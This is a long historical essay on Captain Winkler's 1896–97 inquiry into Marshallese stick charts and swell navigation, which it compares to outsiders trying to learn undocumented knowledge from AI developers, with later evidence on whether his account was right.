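# Captain Winkler's questioning of Marshallese navigators as a precedent for drawing undocumented knowledge from AI developers

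## The stick charts, their keepers and the comparison with AI

Stick charts are lattices of palm ribs and shells that navigators in the Marshall Islands, a group of low atolls in the equatorial Pacific, used to teach how ocean swells behave around land. Chiefs and navigators kept the meaning of the charts secret. In 1896 and 1897 a German naval officer, who signed his work only as Captain Winkler, sought explanations from several chiefs and a navigator, and in 1898 he published the fullest account that any outsider had produced up to then. (Later writers give his first name as Raimund or as Otto.)

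People who want to understand an AI system from outside, such as regulators, auditors and independent researchers, face a similar problem. They can read what the developer (the company that builds the system) has published, and they can usually try the system, but the engineers know things that appear in no document open to outsiders. Can outsiders recover what the engineers know but have not written down, and does Winkler's case show how? The comparison is not an established one, and whether it holds depends on the details of both cases, beginning with what the Marshallese navigators knew.

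### Finding an island by its swells

The Marshalls consist of 29 atolls and five single islands in two roughly parallel chains, Ratak in the east and Ralik in the west. *Wave Navigation in the Marshall Islands* (Genz and colleagues, 2009) notes that the land is so low that sailors can't see the tops of the coconut palms until they are about 20 kilometres away, and that a crew may spend several days out of sight of any island. Strong currents run through the group in opposite directions. The anthropologist Ben Finney writes in *Nautical Cartography and Traditional Navigation in Oceania* that a navigator who misjudged a two-knot current on an overnight passage could sail past the target island the next day without seeing it.

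The navigators dealt with this by reading swells, which are long, regular waves that a distant wind has raised and that keep travelling beyond it. A swell lifts a canoe and passes on, whereas a current carries the canoe along with the water. Several of the Europeans who tried to explain the charts confused the two.

When a swell reaches an island, the part of the crest nearest the shore enters shallow water and slows down, while the part farther out keeps its speed. This makes the crest refract, or bend towards the land, and its two ends wrap around the island. Some of the swell's energy also bounces off the shore, and new, shorter swells can spread from a narrow gap between two islands. Marshallese navigators made some use of all these effects, but according to Finney they concentrated on refraction. Finney's summary draws mainly on Winkler's essay, so agreement between the two does not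 count as confirmation.

Winkler's informants distinguished four swells by name:

| Swell | Comes from | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rilib ("backbone") | East, raised by the northeast trade winds | Strongest of the four, present all year |
| Kaelib | West | Weaker, present all year, very hard for the unpractised to detect |
| Bungdockerik | Southwest | Present all year, as strong as the rilib in the southern islands |
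| Bungdockeing | North | Weakest, felt mainly in the northern islands |

The table is a scheme for thinking about the sea and does not describe it on any particular day. Navigators whom Genz and colleagues interviewed more than a century later still thought in terms of swells from four directions, though they knew from experience that the four are not usually all present.

An east swell and a west swell that bend around the same island meet to the north and south of it. Where their crests cross, the water heaps up into a choppy patch that the navigators called a *bot*, or knot. The crests cross at a wide angle near the island and a narrow one farther out, so navigators could roughly judge the distance to land from the shape of the knot. A row of knots running out from an island forms an *okar*, or root. One informant explained the name to Winkler by saying that following a root leads to the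 palm tree. *A Marshall Islands Chart* (H. U. Hall, 1919) uses a chart in Philadelphia to describe how a canoe bound from Jaluit to Majuro would sail north by the pole star until it reached Majuro's okar, then turn and follow it in.

Winkler's informants warned him that strong currents could push the okar to one side. A crew that missed it could still look for the two arms of the east swell that bend in behind an island. The informants called these arms *rolok*, "something lost", and *nit in kot*, a bird cage or trap. Both names refer to a canoe that has overshot and must turn back.

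### What the charts were

Makers lashed the charts together from the midribs of coconut fronds or the aerial roots of pandanus, a tropical tree. They marked islands with small shells or with the point where sticks crossed. Winkler sorted the charts into three classes, which most later writers have also used.

The *mattang* is a teaching model and need not show a real place. On the one Winkler drew, the point in the middle stands for an island, and the curved sticks on either side stand for the east and west swells bending around it. The points where these sticks cross are the knots. The okar has no stick, so the pupil has to imagine it as a line through the crossings. Some of the straight sticks only hold the frame together, though a teacher could also use them to represent swells.

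The *meddo* covers part of one chain. Winkler's example runs from Ebon in the south to Ailinglapalap in the north, with four more islands in a row between them. An outsider could learn little from the chart alone. One stick shows both a north swell for one island and the bent end of a west swell for another. A stick for a south swell at Mili sits above the island because the maker had no room to tie it below.

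The *rebbelib* shows all or most of the islands in one or both chains. On a rebbelib of the Ralik chain, chevrons mark the knots and cross-sticks show how far away a crew could detect an island.

Winkler may have drawn the lines between his three classes of chart too sharply. Gert Sdouz, in *Zur Wissenschaftsgeschichte der mikronesischen Stabkarten* (2017), a history of research on the charts, thinks it very bold to base three categories on the five charts Winkler had. William Davenport, an anthropologist who worked with Marshallese navigators in the 1950s, counted only two types, the mattang and the meddo, in a 1964 article for the Penn Museum, and classed a chart of nearly the whole island group as a meddo. But all three forms are older than Winkler's visit. The missionary Luther Gulick obtained a rebbelib in 1860, according to Ingo Hennings in *New perspectives on indigenous navigation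 tradition*. Robert Batchelor, in *Extrastate development*, a 2026 study of the charts and colonial rule, describes a set of five charts, including all three forms, that reached British hands in or soon after 1875.

Navigators studied the charts on land and left them there. Batchelor finds general agreement on this among scholars and present-day Marshallese navigators. Hall points to the charts' size, noting that the Philadelphia chart measures 49 by 29 inches and would have been in the way in a small canoe. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since navigators could have made smaller ones. *Traditional Marshallese Stickchart Navigation* (1998), in Dirk Spennemann's collection *Essays on the Marshallese Past*, adds that most charts worked in only one direction, from a given starting island to its targets, and were little use anywhere else. Hennings writes that carrying a chart at sea would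 have put a navigator's skill in question.

The most convincing reason is that the chart did not contain the skill. At sea the navigator crouched in the bow to watch the surface, or lay down in the hull to feel how the swells pitched and rolled the canoe. A chart helped a pupil learn what to look for and a master refresh his memory before leaving. Charts were also personal, and Winkler wrote that even a fully trained navigator might be unable to understand one that someone else had made.

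### Who held the knowledge

Chiefs and navigators were not necessarily the same people. Joseph Genz (2011), in *Navigating the Revival of Voyaging in the Marshall Islands*, explains that navigators worked for a chief, who allowed them to teach only a few apprentices, usually their favourite children. Chiefs competed, and a good navigator was part of a chief's power, so navigators who served different chiefs kept their methods from each other. Separate schools of navigation grew up within families. Hall, however, says that every chief kept his own secret system. The disagreement matters for judging Winkler because most of the people he questioned were chiefs, and a chief could have authority over the knowledge without having mastered it.

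Batchelor considers it almost certain that the teaching included chants as well as charts. The chants listed the signs of the sea and helped the navigator concentrate under strain, and they were also secret. By the 1950s the people who knew them recited them in an archaic form of the language, with hidden meanings that depended partly on the teacher.

This knowledge passed down in more ways than from father to son, although that is often said to be the only way. Some sons did learn from their fathers, including Raymond de Brum, a trading captain whose father was one of Winkler's main helpers. The Library of Congress's *The Unique Seafaring Charts of the Marshall Islands* repeats the father-to-son account, but also mentions that Korent Joel, one of the last experts, learned from his grandfather. Hennings refers more broadly to "certain leading families", and Spennemann writes that the few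 people who received the teaching were "either men or women". Spennemann also reproduces a 1986 account which says that a few women could still steer by the feel of the waves at that time.

Legend also supports treating navigation as family knowledge, with father to son as only one route by which it passed. In the version that the Honolulu Museum of Art gives in *Meto (stick chart)*, a woman named Litarmelu, from Namdrik Atoll, took in a stranger who had washed ashore and whom the rest of the community did not want. She later taught navigation to their son Lainjin, first with stick charts on land and then in a canoe. Spennemann gives a rival story, in which a man called Tarmelu learned the teaching chart on Ebon from an uncle who came from the Caroline Islands, and brought it home to Lae. Neither legend is evidence of who taught whom in the 1890s, but together they suggest that Marshallese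 storytellers saw nothing odd in a woman or an uncle as the teacher.

The restriction has remained since the voyages ended. Genz's *Resolving Ambivalence in Marshallese Navigation* (2016) describes a continuing reluctance to share what families still know about the waves.

### Explanations before Winkler

Outsiders had been trying to explain the charts for more than thirty years when Winkler began. Gulick, who had lived on Ebon, published the first description in 1862. He thought the sticks represented "the currents or waves to be met" and that the islands were where the lines join. He also reported that the chiefs wanted to keep the method to themselves, and that the first person to reveal it to the missionaries was threatened with death. Hall, in 1919, calls this person the wife of a chief, but Gulick wrote "the husband of a chief" in the text that Sdouz reprints. Gulick is the better authority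 on his own informant, and his wording implies that the chief was a woman.

Franz Hernsheim, a German merchant and later consul, sketched a chart in 1880 and said the sticks represented waves. In 1883 he added what islanders had told him about navigation. The islanders steered by the stars and by large waves that kept a set direction in each season. They waited days or weeks for calm weather, sailed for two or three days, and turned back if they had found neither land nor the expected wave signs. Winkler later published a similar account.

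A local museum asked Ludwig Friederichsen, a Hamburg geographer, to interpret five charts that had arrived with no proper explanation. Friederichsen believed that currents cause swells, and he concluded that Hernsheim had made a mistake because some of his arrows ran against the known current. But swells come from distant winds and can cross a current at any angle, so the objection fails. Hernsheim, a merchant who had listened to the islanders, was closer to the truth.

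Robert Louis Stevenson and his wife Fanny acquired charts at Jaluit in June 1890. Fanny wrote in her diary that the sticks represented currents, winds and days of sailing. The couple and the German officials tried and failed to match a chart to a European map, and neither a man who had lived in the islands for thirty years nor an islander they consulted could help. The maker was away, so they decided to ask him later for a full key.

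The naturalist Otto Finsch went further and doubted that the charts had anything to do with navigation. He had asked the most experienced sailors he could find to make charts and explain them, and had learned only where a few islands lay. In 1893 he wrote that the islanders knew very little about the charts, which had perhaps arisen only through contact with white seamen. In the passage that Sdouz quotes, Finsch does not consider that his informants might have known more than they were willing to say. His objection that no trained seaman had made a long voyage in a Marshallese canoe to test the charts still holds.

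Erwin Steinbach, a German doctor stationed on Jaluit from 1891 to 1894, rejected Finsch's view. He thought some sticks showed the directions of stars at certain seasons and others the course of currents and swells, and he warned that outsiders understood them only after long inquiry.

So the idea that the sticks were related to waves was in print well before 1896, but nobody had yet explained which stick stood for which swell, or how the crossing of two swells could bring a canoe to land. Winkler supplied these details, which he got only on his second attempt, with the help of go-betweens whom the chiefs and the navigator trusted.

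### The other half of the comparison

An AI system also comes out of a long process, and outsiders mostly see only the result. The developer gathers and filters a very large body of text, code, images and other data. In pretraining, engineers run a learning procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts these data well. In post-training, they adjust the model further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that human judges, other models or automatic checks score highly. Staff and sometimes outside testers then measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour, and the developer normally publishes a system card, a document describing the model's training, tests and risks. The public uses a deployed AI system, which combines the model with standing instructions, filters that block certain requests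 or answers, and the software that serves it to users. Developers keep changing these parts after release, sometimes without a new system card.

A system card is only loosely comparable to a stick chart. Outsiders hold both and cannot fully read either, but a developer writes a system card for strangers, whereas a navigator made a chart for himself or for a pupil who was learning the rest by word of mouth. An engineer's internal notes and configuration files are a closer parallel, because they too make sense mainly to people who already know the background. An outsider who obtained them might be in much the same position as the Stevensons with their chart.

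In this report, "elicitation" means drawing knowledge out of people by questioning and observation. In AI testing, the word usually means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training, so that a test does not underrate it. Both can happen in a single conversation, for instance when an auditor asks an engineer which prompts bring out a model's best performance. But they call for different methods. A tester can put the same question to a model ten thousand times and start afresh each time, whereas an engineer, like a Marshallese chief, remembers the last time someone asked and may wonder why the questioner wants to know.

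## How Winkler obtained his explanation

Winkler is the main source on his own inquiry. His 1898 article in the German naval journal *Marine-Rundschau* begins with an account of how he conducted it, and Sdouz reprints long passages of that account in German. Winkler wrote for other officers and sometimes joked at the chiefs' expense. He conveys the islanders' view of the sessions only where he repeats their complaints.

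### Behind closed windows, July 1896

Winkler had commanded the *Bussard*, which Hennings describes as a 76-metre light cruiser built for colonial service, since October 1895. In July 1896 Winkler brought it to Jaluit, the seat of the German administration, to help disarm rebellious islanders on some of the atolls, so the chiefs were dealing with a warship captain on police duty.

Georg Irmer, the governor, gave Winkler two stick charts. He could do so because, as Hall points out, the taboo covered only the knowledge of how to make and use the charts, so foreigners at Jaluit could own charts without being able to read them. The Humboldt Forum's *Stabkarte*, an online catalogue entry, names Irmer as the collector of a chart from the Ralik chain before 1898. Irmer told Winkler that only a few of the old chiefs knew the secret of the charts. He had tried to get explanations from them but, as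 a layman, could not interpret what they told him. Ethnologists in Germany were eager for an answer, so Irmer urged Winkler to try, and offered to use all his influence to help him.

Irmer used his influence to bring in Lojak, a chief highly regarded as a leader of canoe fleets. They met one morning in the governor's offices, where Lojak first had every window closed, although the temperature was 34 degrees. Ladjur, Irmer's Marshallese servant, interpreted, and he faced death if he passed the secret on. After what he called a long sweat bath, Winkler had the same answer that other foreigners had got before him, that the shells stood for islands and the lines for "currents". He was told that the islanders knew these currents, and that on a voyage a man in the bow watched the water and set the course by the currents and the chart.

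Winkler objected that nobody can see a current in the open sea. Repeated cross-questioning got him no further, and he wrote that he could only conclude the islanders must have a sixth sense. Hall tells a similar story about W. Churchill, a student of Pacific languages who sailed with a Marshallese pilot. The pilot pointed at a sign in the water, set a new course by it, and grew petulant when Churchill could not see anything there. Hall thought the pilot was deceiving himself, but the story also suggests that Winkler might have done no better in a canoe, at least on a first trip.

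Winkler later blamed the failure on the poor interpreter and on his own lack of practice in following how the islanders thought and expressed themselves. Ladjur could translate only into English, which was a foreign language for both him and Winkler. His word "currents" also seems to have had a loose local meaning. Hall, writing about one of the charts that Stevenson brought back from Jaluit, says the ocean swells are "called on the chart 'currents'". With "swells" in place of "currents", Lojak's answer is a fair short summary of what Winkler published two years later. Lojak may well have told Winkler the essential point in 1896 through an interpreter who didn't know the right English word.

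Batchelor, by contrast, says that Lojak refused to tell Winkler or Ladjur anything substantial. Lojak probably did hold something back, since he was reluctant again the following year. But a chief who meant to reveal nothing had little reason to shut the windows, unless he did it for show. The threat to Ladjur may also have limited what Winkler learned, because it gave the interpreter a good reason to say as little as possible.

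Irmer's authority got Winkler a session and an answer, but Winkler could not understand the answer. Earlier inquirers had been content with "currents", but Winkler knew from his training as a seaman that the explanation couldn't work as it stood, and he did not publish it.

### A year of asking other foreigners

Winkler hung the two charts in his cabin, and over the next year he discussed them with visitors, including British naval officers and men in Sydney and New Zealand who knew the South Seas well. All of them were curious, but none could say exactly how the charts worked.

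Shortly before Winkler returned to the Marshalls in 1897, he met the zoologist Benedict Friedlaender in Samoa. Friedlaender belonged to the Polynesian Society, which published a journal in New Zealand, and told Winkler that the society considered the question very important. He also gave Winkler a picture of one of Stevenson's charts, which J. E. Newell had published in that journal in 1895. Newell could say little about the chart except that it had been used to teach the young the direction of the currents and the position of the islands. Friedlaender asked Winkler to try to decipher its lines as well.

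### Kessler and his brother Nelu

The *Bussard* returned to Jaluit on 26 November 1897. The trading schooner *Neptun* was at anchor there, having arrived the day before with its owner and captain, Otto Kessler. He had been away in the Gilbert Islands since August, so the *Bussard* would have missed him if it had come in September or October. The governor's house was empty, which suggests that Irmer, who had arranged the first session, was not there to arrange another.

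Kessler had sailed among the Marshall and Gilbert Islands for more than ten years. He spoke Marshallese almost fluently, was on very friendly terms with the chiefs, and had a bond of brotherhood with one of them, Nelu. Sdouz, who owns some of Kessler's papers and wants to restore his share of the credit, may be partial. But Winkler was just as emphatic, writing that he had found in Kessler someone who could really help him.

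Kessler knew nothing precise about the charts. Either he had never asked, or he had asked and his friends had not told him. A decade of trust had not been enough to bring out the knowledge. Winkler added persistence and the questions of a trained seaman, and Kessler got people to listen to those questions.

Nelu went first because he could not refuse his brother anything. He talked freely and seemed to tell everything he knew, which delighted the two Germans. Each evening Winkler tried to organize what he had heard that day, but he found so many contradictions that almost every day he had to cross out everything he had written. He and Kessler eventually decided that Nelu no longer knew enough, and that constant beer drinking had left him too dull to give a clear account.

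Through the bond of brotherhood Winkler had gained a willing informant, but the evening's work on the notes suggested that Nelu was unreliable. Without that work, Winkler might have gone home with Nelu's first version. The contradictions in the notes were not necessarily Nelu's fault, however. Kessler's translation could have introduced some, and so could Winkler's expectation that each stick had one fixed meaning. One stick on Winkler's meddo represents two different swells, and an honest informant who explained such a stick on two different days could easily have seemed to contradict himself. Winkler doesn't appear to have considered this possibility, and Nelu's own account is missing.

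### What moved Lojak

Winkler and Kessler brought in Lojak, who at first did not want to speak openly. When he heard that Nelu had already told them everything, he softened and answered their questions. Psychologists who study interviewing have since examined this kind of tactic. The claim was true in a narrow sense, because Nelu probably had told all he knew, but Lojak can't have guessed how much of it Winkler had crossed out. Winkler does not mention whether they also let Lojak hear what Nelu had said. If they did, any later agreement between the two chiefs proves less than it seems to.

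The sessions lasted hours and required great patience. The chiefs disliked sitting still while two foreigners pressed them for information, and they found it uncomfortable to express themselves exactly. Winkler thought they were also unable to do it. He often had to break off because they had become too discontented. Lojak once told him bluntly that he had never seen such a stupid fellow. He said that he told Winkler the same thing every day, that Winkler kept coming back with the same stupid questions, and that he would now say nothing more.

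Winkler tells the story of Lojak's outburst as a joke, but it suggests that by this stage much of the difficulty was Winkler's own trouble understanding. If Lojak was right, his answers stayed the same from one day to the next, unlike Nelu's. Asking again gave Winkler another chance to understand and let him compare Lojak's answers with each other.

A glass of champagne, which Lojak loved, made him friendly again. As a last resort, Winkler kept a still very shiny uniform coat in his sleeping cabin, which he had promised to Lojak for continuing to answer all his questions nicely. Lojak was very jealous of Kabua, a chief of equal standing, who had received such a coat from an earlier commander and wore it on festive occasions. Reminding Lojak of the coat always worked, and Winkler gave it to him at the end.

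These inducements kept Lojak in his seat, but there is no sign that they improved what he said. Sdouz suspects that the informants had made up everything up to that point to earn rewards. Winkler's offer gives some grounds for this suspicion, because he had promised the coat for answers, whether or not they were true, so anyone who wanted it had a reason never to say "I don't know".

One exchange, however, counts against the idea that the navigators invented everything they told Winkler. On the rebbelib that Winkler numbered chart IV, the shells lay far from the true positions of the islands. When Winkler objected, Lojak could not see the problem and said that the positions did not matter at all for this rebbelib's purpose. In Winkler's account, its main purpose was to show the different swells and their paths. An informant who was inventing answers to please a naval officer would more likely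 have apologised for the error or moved the shells. Lojak instead rejected the assumption that the shells should match the islands' positions, and told Winkler something he had not thought to ask about.

### The interview behind the hut

Winkler had gaps in his understanding that he could not fill with the means at his disposal. Jochem de Brum, who came from Likiep, an atoll in the Ratak chain, then offered to help. According to the usual account, de Brum was the son of a Portuguese father and a Marshallese mother. He questioned another islander alone, behind the man's hut, while Winkler stayed away. Batchelor identifies this man as Laumanuan, a navigator. Albert Schück, a retired seaman who published the first book on the charts in 1902, adds that Laumanuan was a subordinate of Lojak.

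Winkler did not hear the most productive conversation of his inquiry. He wrote that it finally cleared up most of what had been obscure to him. It gave him explanations of the charts he numbered I to IV and, above all, the meaning of the terms that went with them. Schück likewise names Laumanuan as the principal informant and de Brum as the principal interpreter.

Several things had changed at once. Laumanuan was a navigator, whereas Nelu and Lojak were chiefs. De Brum could talk to him alone, with no German captain in between and no chief listening. Any of these changes might explain why the answers became clearer, and the record does not show which of them did.

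Sdouz calls the method more than questionable and adds that de Brum did not even live on Jaluit. Where he lived matters only if he was unfamiliar with local names or practice. The more serious weakness is that the interview was private, so Winkler could not hear Laumanuan's words, watch him handle a chart or ask a further question on the spot. De Brum later taught navigation to his son Raymond, so he may already have understood the subject in 1897. That would have made him a far better interpreter than Ladjur, but he could also have filled a gap from his own knowledge without Winkler noticing.

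Laumanuan and his chief, Lojak, may also not have been independent witnesses. As a navigator, Laumanuan needed Lojak's permission to teach, and Lojak stood to receive a coat if the questioning succeeded. Laumanuan may therefore have spoken because Lojak told him to. If so, where the two agreed, they may only have been repeating what one household taught.

### How the story changed in retelling

Augustin Krämer, a naval doctor and naturalist, had travelled from Samoa on the *Bussard* and was at Jaluit during the second round. He wrote that Winkler had the chiefs come aboard every day to explain the secrets of their navigation. His account supports the main points of Winkler's story, although Krämer was busy with his own research on shore. Hans Nevermann, an ethnologist, retold the episode in 1938 in the published results of a large German expedition.

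| Account | Informants in 1897 | Interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Winkler (1898), as Sdouz gives it | Nelu, then Lojak, then another islander in private | Kessler, then de Brum |
| Krämer (1906) | Nelu, Lojak and Kabua | Not mentioned |
| Schück (1902) | Nelu and Lojak, but chiefly Laumanuan | Kessler, then chiefly de Brum |
| Nevermann (1938) | Nelu, as an informant of Krämer's | Kessler left out |
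| Batchelor (2026) | Lojak, then Laumanuan | De Brum only |

Kabua's part in the explanation is uncertain. Krämer counts him among the chiefs who gave explanations, but in the passages that Sdouz quotes, Winkler mentions him only as the owner of the other coat. The sources also differ on Winkler's first name. Sdouz and Hennings call him Raimund, while Batchelor calls him Otto. Otto was Kessler's first name, so someone may have confused the two captains, though nothing proves it.

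Batchelor's order of events differs from Winkler's, and this matters more than the name. Batchelor has Winkler hearing about currents only when he asked around after the session with Lojak, but Winkler places that answer in the session itself. Batchelor then goes from Ladjur to de Brum, omitting Kessler and Nelu, and describes Laumanuan's answers as vague. He concludes that such contacts "hardly count" as the work of go-betweens. But Kessler interpreted for Winkler, and the first chief to talk did so because he regarded Kessler as a brother, which makes that conclusion difficult to maintain. Winkler also says the private interview removed most of the obscurities, which conflicts with calling Laumanuan's answers vague.

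Batchelor's deeper criticism is that Winkler and other Germans attempted to redefine the charts as pictures of swells. The criticism has some merit. By objecting to currents in 1896, Winkler had shown Lojak which answer he would not accept, and Winkler asked the same question again a year later. His informants could have explained the charts by swells because he seemed to want that answer. But the idea did not begin with Winkler, since the merchant Hernsheim had already reported in the 1880s that islanders steered by large waves. A wish to please Winkler also would not explain a whole vocabulary of named swells and crossings.

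Sdouz finds that writers after Schück no longer mentioned the go-betweens, Kessler and de Brum, in connection with the charts, and that Krämer came to be credited with explaining the charts. One result was that later readers misjudged the gaps in Winkler's account. A leaflet that the Berlin ethnological museum issued in 1971 suggested that his informants had forgotten some of the meanings and found it hard to explain to a layman what was obvious to them. Sdouz argues that neither reason can be right, because Kessler, who spoke Marshallese so well, had helped. But Kessler's command of the language could not restore what an informant had forgotten. And since he knew no more about the charts than Winkler did, he could not have noticed what an expert had left out as too obvious to mention.

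### Thirteen terms, five charts and a warning

The article explained 13 terms connected with swells, presumably including *bot*, *okar* and the names of the four main swells. It then went through five charts, which Winkler gave to the ethnological museum in Berlin. The Ethnologisches Museum's catalogue entry *Stabkarte* records one chart from him, measuring 158 by 76.5 centimetres.

According to Winkler, the charts showed how the water behaved, so they were not really sea charts. Chiefs' sons learned from them, and they helped to settle disputes among the chiefs leading a fleet when the signs in the water had been unclear. Of the five charts, only chart II mainly showed where the islands lay. Its shells were in roughly the right places, and Winkler suspected that its makers had drawn on European charts, or on what they had learned from using them. He had heard that in earlier times the positions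 were often quite wrong. He was therefore aware that foreign knowledge could already have influenced the evidence.

Chart V is the weakest part of the set. Winkler does not list it among the charts that the private interview helped to explain, and he ends his discussion of it by saying that the lines he has not named have no special meaning and only hold the others together. Sdouz thinks this sentence is typical of the quality of the analysis. Winkler may be correct, since a lattice does need some sticks for support. But a questioner whose informants had stopped answering would write the same thing, and a reader cannot tell which happened.

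Winkler also showed his informants the picture of Stevenson's chart, as Friedlaender had asked. They would not interpret it. They said one could imagine all sorts of things from the lines, depending on which way round one laid the chart and where one supposed the islands to be, and nobody could know what its maker had had in mind. They could easily and safely have invented a reading, since Winkler had no means of contradicting them, so their refusal is the best single reason to doubt that they were making things up for champagne. It also shows a limit to what Winkler had achieved, because the vocabulary and the explanations of particular charts he had collected would not let him read a chart by an unknown maker.

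Winkler warned that some of the explanations would not survive a strict scientific examination, and he had at first thought them untenable himself. He was reporting what the islanders had told him about how they had worked things out and what they claimed to perceive at sea, not proposing a theory of his own to defend later. He had no opportunity to check whether those perceptions were correct. He also acknowledged that a wrong explanation or translation could have introduced errors, although he had taken great care and repeatedly checked what he had heard.

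To Sdouz this does not sound like a man convinced by his own results, but it can equally be taken as a sign of a careful reporter. Winkler left in explanations he had found implausible instead of trimming them to fit his own idea of the sea. This makes the article a better source for what his informants said, though not for whether it was true. More damagingly, he did not regularly record who had told him what. He names Lojak as the source for chart IV, but for much of the rest a reader can't tell whether the information came from the chief, the navigator or de Brum. Winkler also thanked several Germans at Jaluit, including the trader Adolph Capelle and the judge, Senfft, partly for information of their own, so some of what he printed may have come from other foreigners.

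Most English-speaking writers have known the article only through the Smithsonian Institution's 1901 translation, which includes notes by the translator. Scientific American's *On Sea Charts Formerly used in the Marshall Islands* (1905) has the same title. Hennings reports that Thomas Joyce, who described a chart in the British Museum in 1908, found the translation unpolished and in parts "almost grotesque". Laumanuan's explanations reached these writers through de Brum, Winkler and a translator.

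The *Bussard* left Jaluit on 13 December 1897, after 17 days, and Kessler sailed for the Gilberts the same day. Winkler hoped that others with more time would use his work as a basis for further inquiries and correct its mistakes.

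## Was Winkler's account right?

Winkler's inquiry is a poor model if he got the charts wrong. His article makes three claims that need to be tested separately: that the sticks stand for swells, that the charts were used to teach navigation, and that the details are correct, including the four named swells, the okar and the readings of particular charts. Later evidence supports the first two claims but is mixed on the details. Nobody has yet confirmed how an okar could form far enough out at sea to guide a canoe.

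### What later navigators made of the sticks

The best evidence about the sticks comes from Marshallese navigators who never met Winkler. In 1958 James Milne of Ebon, a fully trained navigator, gave Davenport a mattang, which Davenport described in his Penn Museum article. Most mattangs show two swell patterns, but this one showed four, and how each might reflect, refract and meet the others. A pair of opposed curved sticks with a straight stick between them represented each pattern.

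Much fuller evidence came from a project that began in 2005. Korent Joel, a retired ship's captain, wanted to revive Marshallese navigation before he and the other experts died. Earnshaw (2014) reports that he had trained as a child on the reef at Rongelap, a northern atoll. Joseph Genz and Alson Kelen, the director of a canoe-building school, spent 16 months learning from Joel and other experts on several atolls. They worked in Marshallese and asked the navigators to correct their understanding of each idea. The experts lashed together lattices whose curves stood for swells, and Genz found these "strikingly similar" to those Winkler and Schück had published.

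By then Winkler's explanation had been in print in English for a century, so some of it could have reached the islands through books. But if the experts had learned from his article, they would probably have used his labels, and they did not always do so.

In addition, some sticks may represent something other than swells. In 1912, the German ethnologist Paul Hambruch explained a rebbelib in the Hamburg museum. In his key, which Hennings reproduces, most lines stand for swells and their crossings, but one stands for seasonal currents.

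According to Genz and colleagues, the modern experts could read a single lattice, which they called a *wapepe*, in three ways. In the first, the centre is an island and four curves show the swells that approach it. In the second, the centre is still an island, and the (points) where the curves cross mark the signs that a crew would meet on each side of it. In the third, the whole lattice is the ocean, with islands at the middle of each edge and straight sticks for the routes between them. The same stick can therefore mean different things, which may explain some of the contradictions in Nelu's answers.

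Writers who doubted much else, including Hall in 1919, have accepted that the charts were for teaching. *The Significance of Marshallese Stick Charts*, a 1967 article in the Royal Institute of Navigation's journal, concluded that they were memory aids "of no great antiquity", used to help navigators and train new ones. Its sources included Winkler's article and conversations with an Anton de Brum, so it was not a fully independent check.

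### Copied, invented or made to sell

Hall suspected that the stick charts began as imitations of the charts on foreign ships. The Russian commander Otto von Kotzebue visited the Marshalls in 1817 with the poet Adelbert von Chamisso, and neither mentioned a stick chart. Kotzebue did describe islanders setting out stones in the sand to show him where islands lay. Hall thought ships' charts later gave islanders the idea of joining such marks with sticks. Secrecy does not fully explain Kotzebue's silence, because the taboo covered the method and not the charts themselves.

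But the charts' origin doesn't settle what they mean, since a navigator could borrow the idea of a map and fill it with his own knowledge. The positions of the islands could have come from foreign charts, as Winkler suspected of his chart II. Foreign charts are a much less likely source for the swells, because Winkler had shown his charts to naval officers for a year and none could explain the lines.

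Hall also objected that men sitting so close to the water could not see enough of a swell to recognise a particular place in it. He concluded that the pilots sincerely believed in a power they did not have. This objection assumes the pilots relied on sight, but the navigators in Genz's project detected swells by feeling the canoe move. Only a test at sea can settle whether the pilots were deceiving themselves.

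Sdouz suspects the informants of inventing answers to earn rewards. If they had invented the vocabulary, navigators on other atolls would probably not have known it a century later. But the experts whom Genz and colleagues interviewed used two terms that Winkler had printed, *nit in kōt* (his *nit in kot*) for the waves behind an island and *booj* (his *bot*) for the knots where swells cross. They explained the first term differently. Winkler's informants compared the place to a trap for a canoe that had sailed too far, while the modern experts compared the crossing waves to the bars of a birdcage. An explanation might well change in this way when people pass a term on by word of mouth. This evidence indicates that the informants did not invent the vocabulary, but they could still have invented the meanings they gave to some of the sticks.

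Sdouz goes further and proposes that the charts had a social or mythological meaning, not a navigational one. They did have social importance, but trained navigators explained them as models of waves in the 1950s and again in the 2000s, and Sdouz offers no comparable testimony for a purely social meaning.

The trade in charts is a more serious problem for anyone checking Winkler's account against museum collections. Sdouz cites research by the ethnologist Anna-Maria Brandstetter on Adolf Rittscher, a captain who worked for a German trading company in the islands from 1902 to 1904. Rittscher sold charts to museums and other collectors, and 21 of these charts are now in twelve collections. The charts form two series of nearly identical pieces and came with certificates in which local experts explained them. Islanders probably made them to order. In the article's English summary, Sdouz says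 Brandstetter proved that most charts acquired after 1900 were tourist goods, but 21 charts from one seller cannot prove that.

Rittscher's trade began too late to affect Winkler's five charts, but islanders were making charts for foreigners before it began. Finsch had asked for some, and in 1890 a German official at Jaluit promised to have one made for Stevenson. A chart made to order can still be accurate if its maker knows the subject. Once Winkler's article was in print, however, a seller or maker could have fitted a new chart to it, so a later chart that agrees with Winkler may just be based on his article.

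### What the instruments found

Genz and colleagues compared the navigators' explanations with several kinds of physical evidence. They used 40 years of reconstructed wave data to find which swells reach the islands in each season. They studied a satellite image of Mejit, an island with no neighbours close enough to disturb the waves, and ran a computer model of an east swell arriving there. Near Majuro and Arno, two atolls within sight of each other, they used a floating buoy to record the height, frequency and direction of the waves for half an hour at a time. Joel guided them to places where he recognised a sign, and they took measurements at about 1, 20 and 40 kilometres from shore.

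| Sign | Navigators' explanation | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Nit in kōt*, downwind of an island | The east swell splits around the island and its two halves cross | The satellite image shows the crossing, and in the model it continues for tens of kilometres. The buoy readings fit but are not conclusive. |
| *Jur in okme* and *kāāj in rōjep*, upwind of an island | The east swell bounces back and heaps up the waves behind it | The buoy recorded no reflected waves, and the model could not simulate them. |
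| *Dilep* ("backbone"), between two islands | Opposing swells cross in a line of knots | The buoy recorded only an east swell. |
| Four main swells | Swells arrive from all four directions | One swell dominates all year, from the northeast in winter and the southeast in summer. |

The first row supports what Winkler's informants told him about the bent arms of the east swell behind an island. This detail of his account has the strongest physical support.

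Hennings adds a satellite image from March 2006 in which swells cross behind Swains Island, in American Samoa. He marks the line of crossings as an okar and treats such images as proof of what the charts show. The image confirms that swells bend and cross in this way, but Swains is far from the Marshalls. The line also runs southwest from the island while the main swell comes from the northeast, so it looks like nit in kōt, which needs only one swell, rather than Winkler's okar, which needs two.

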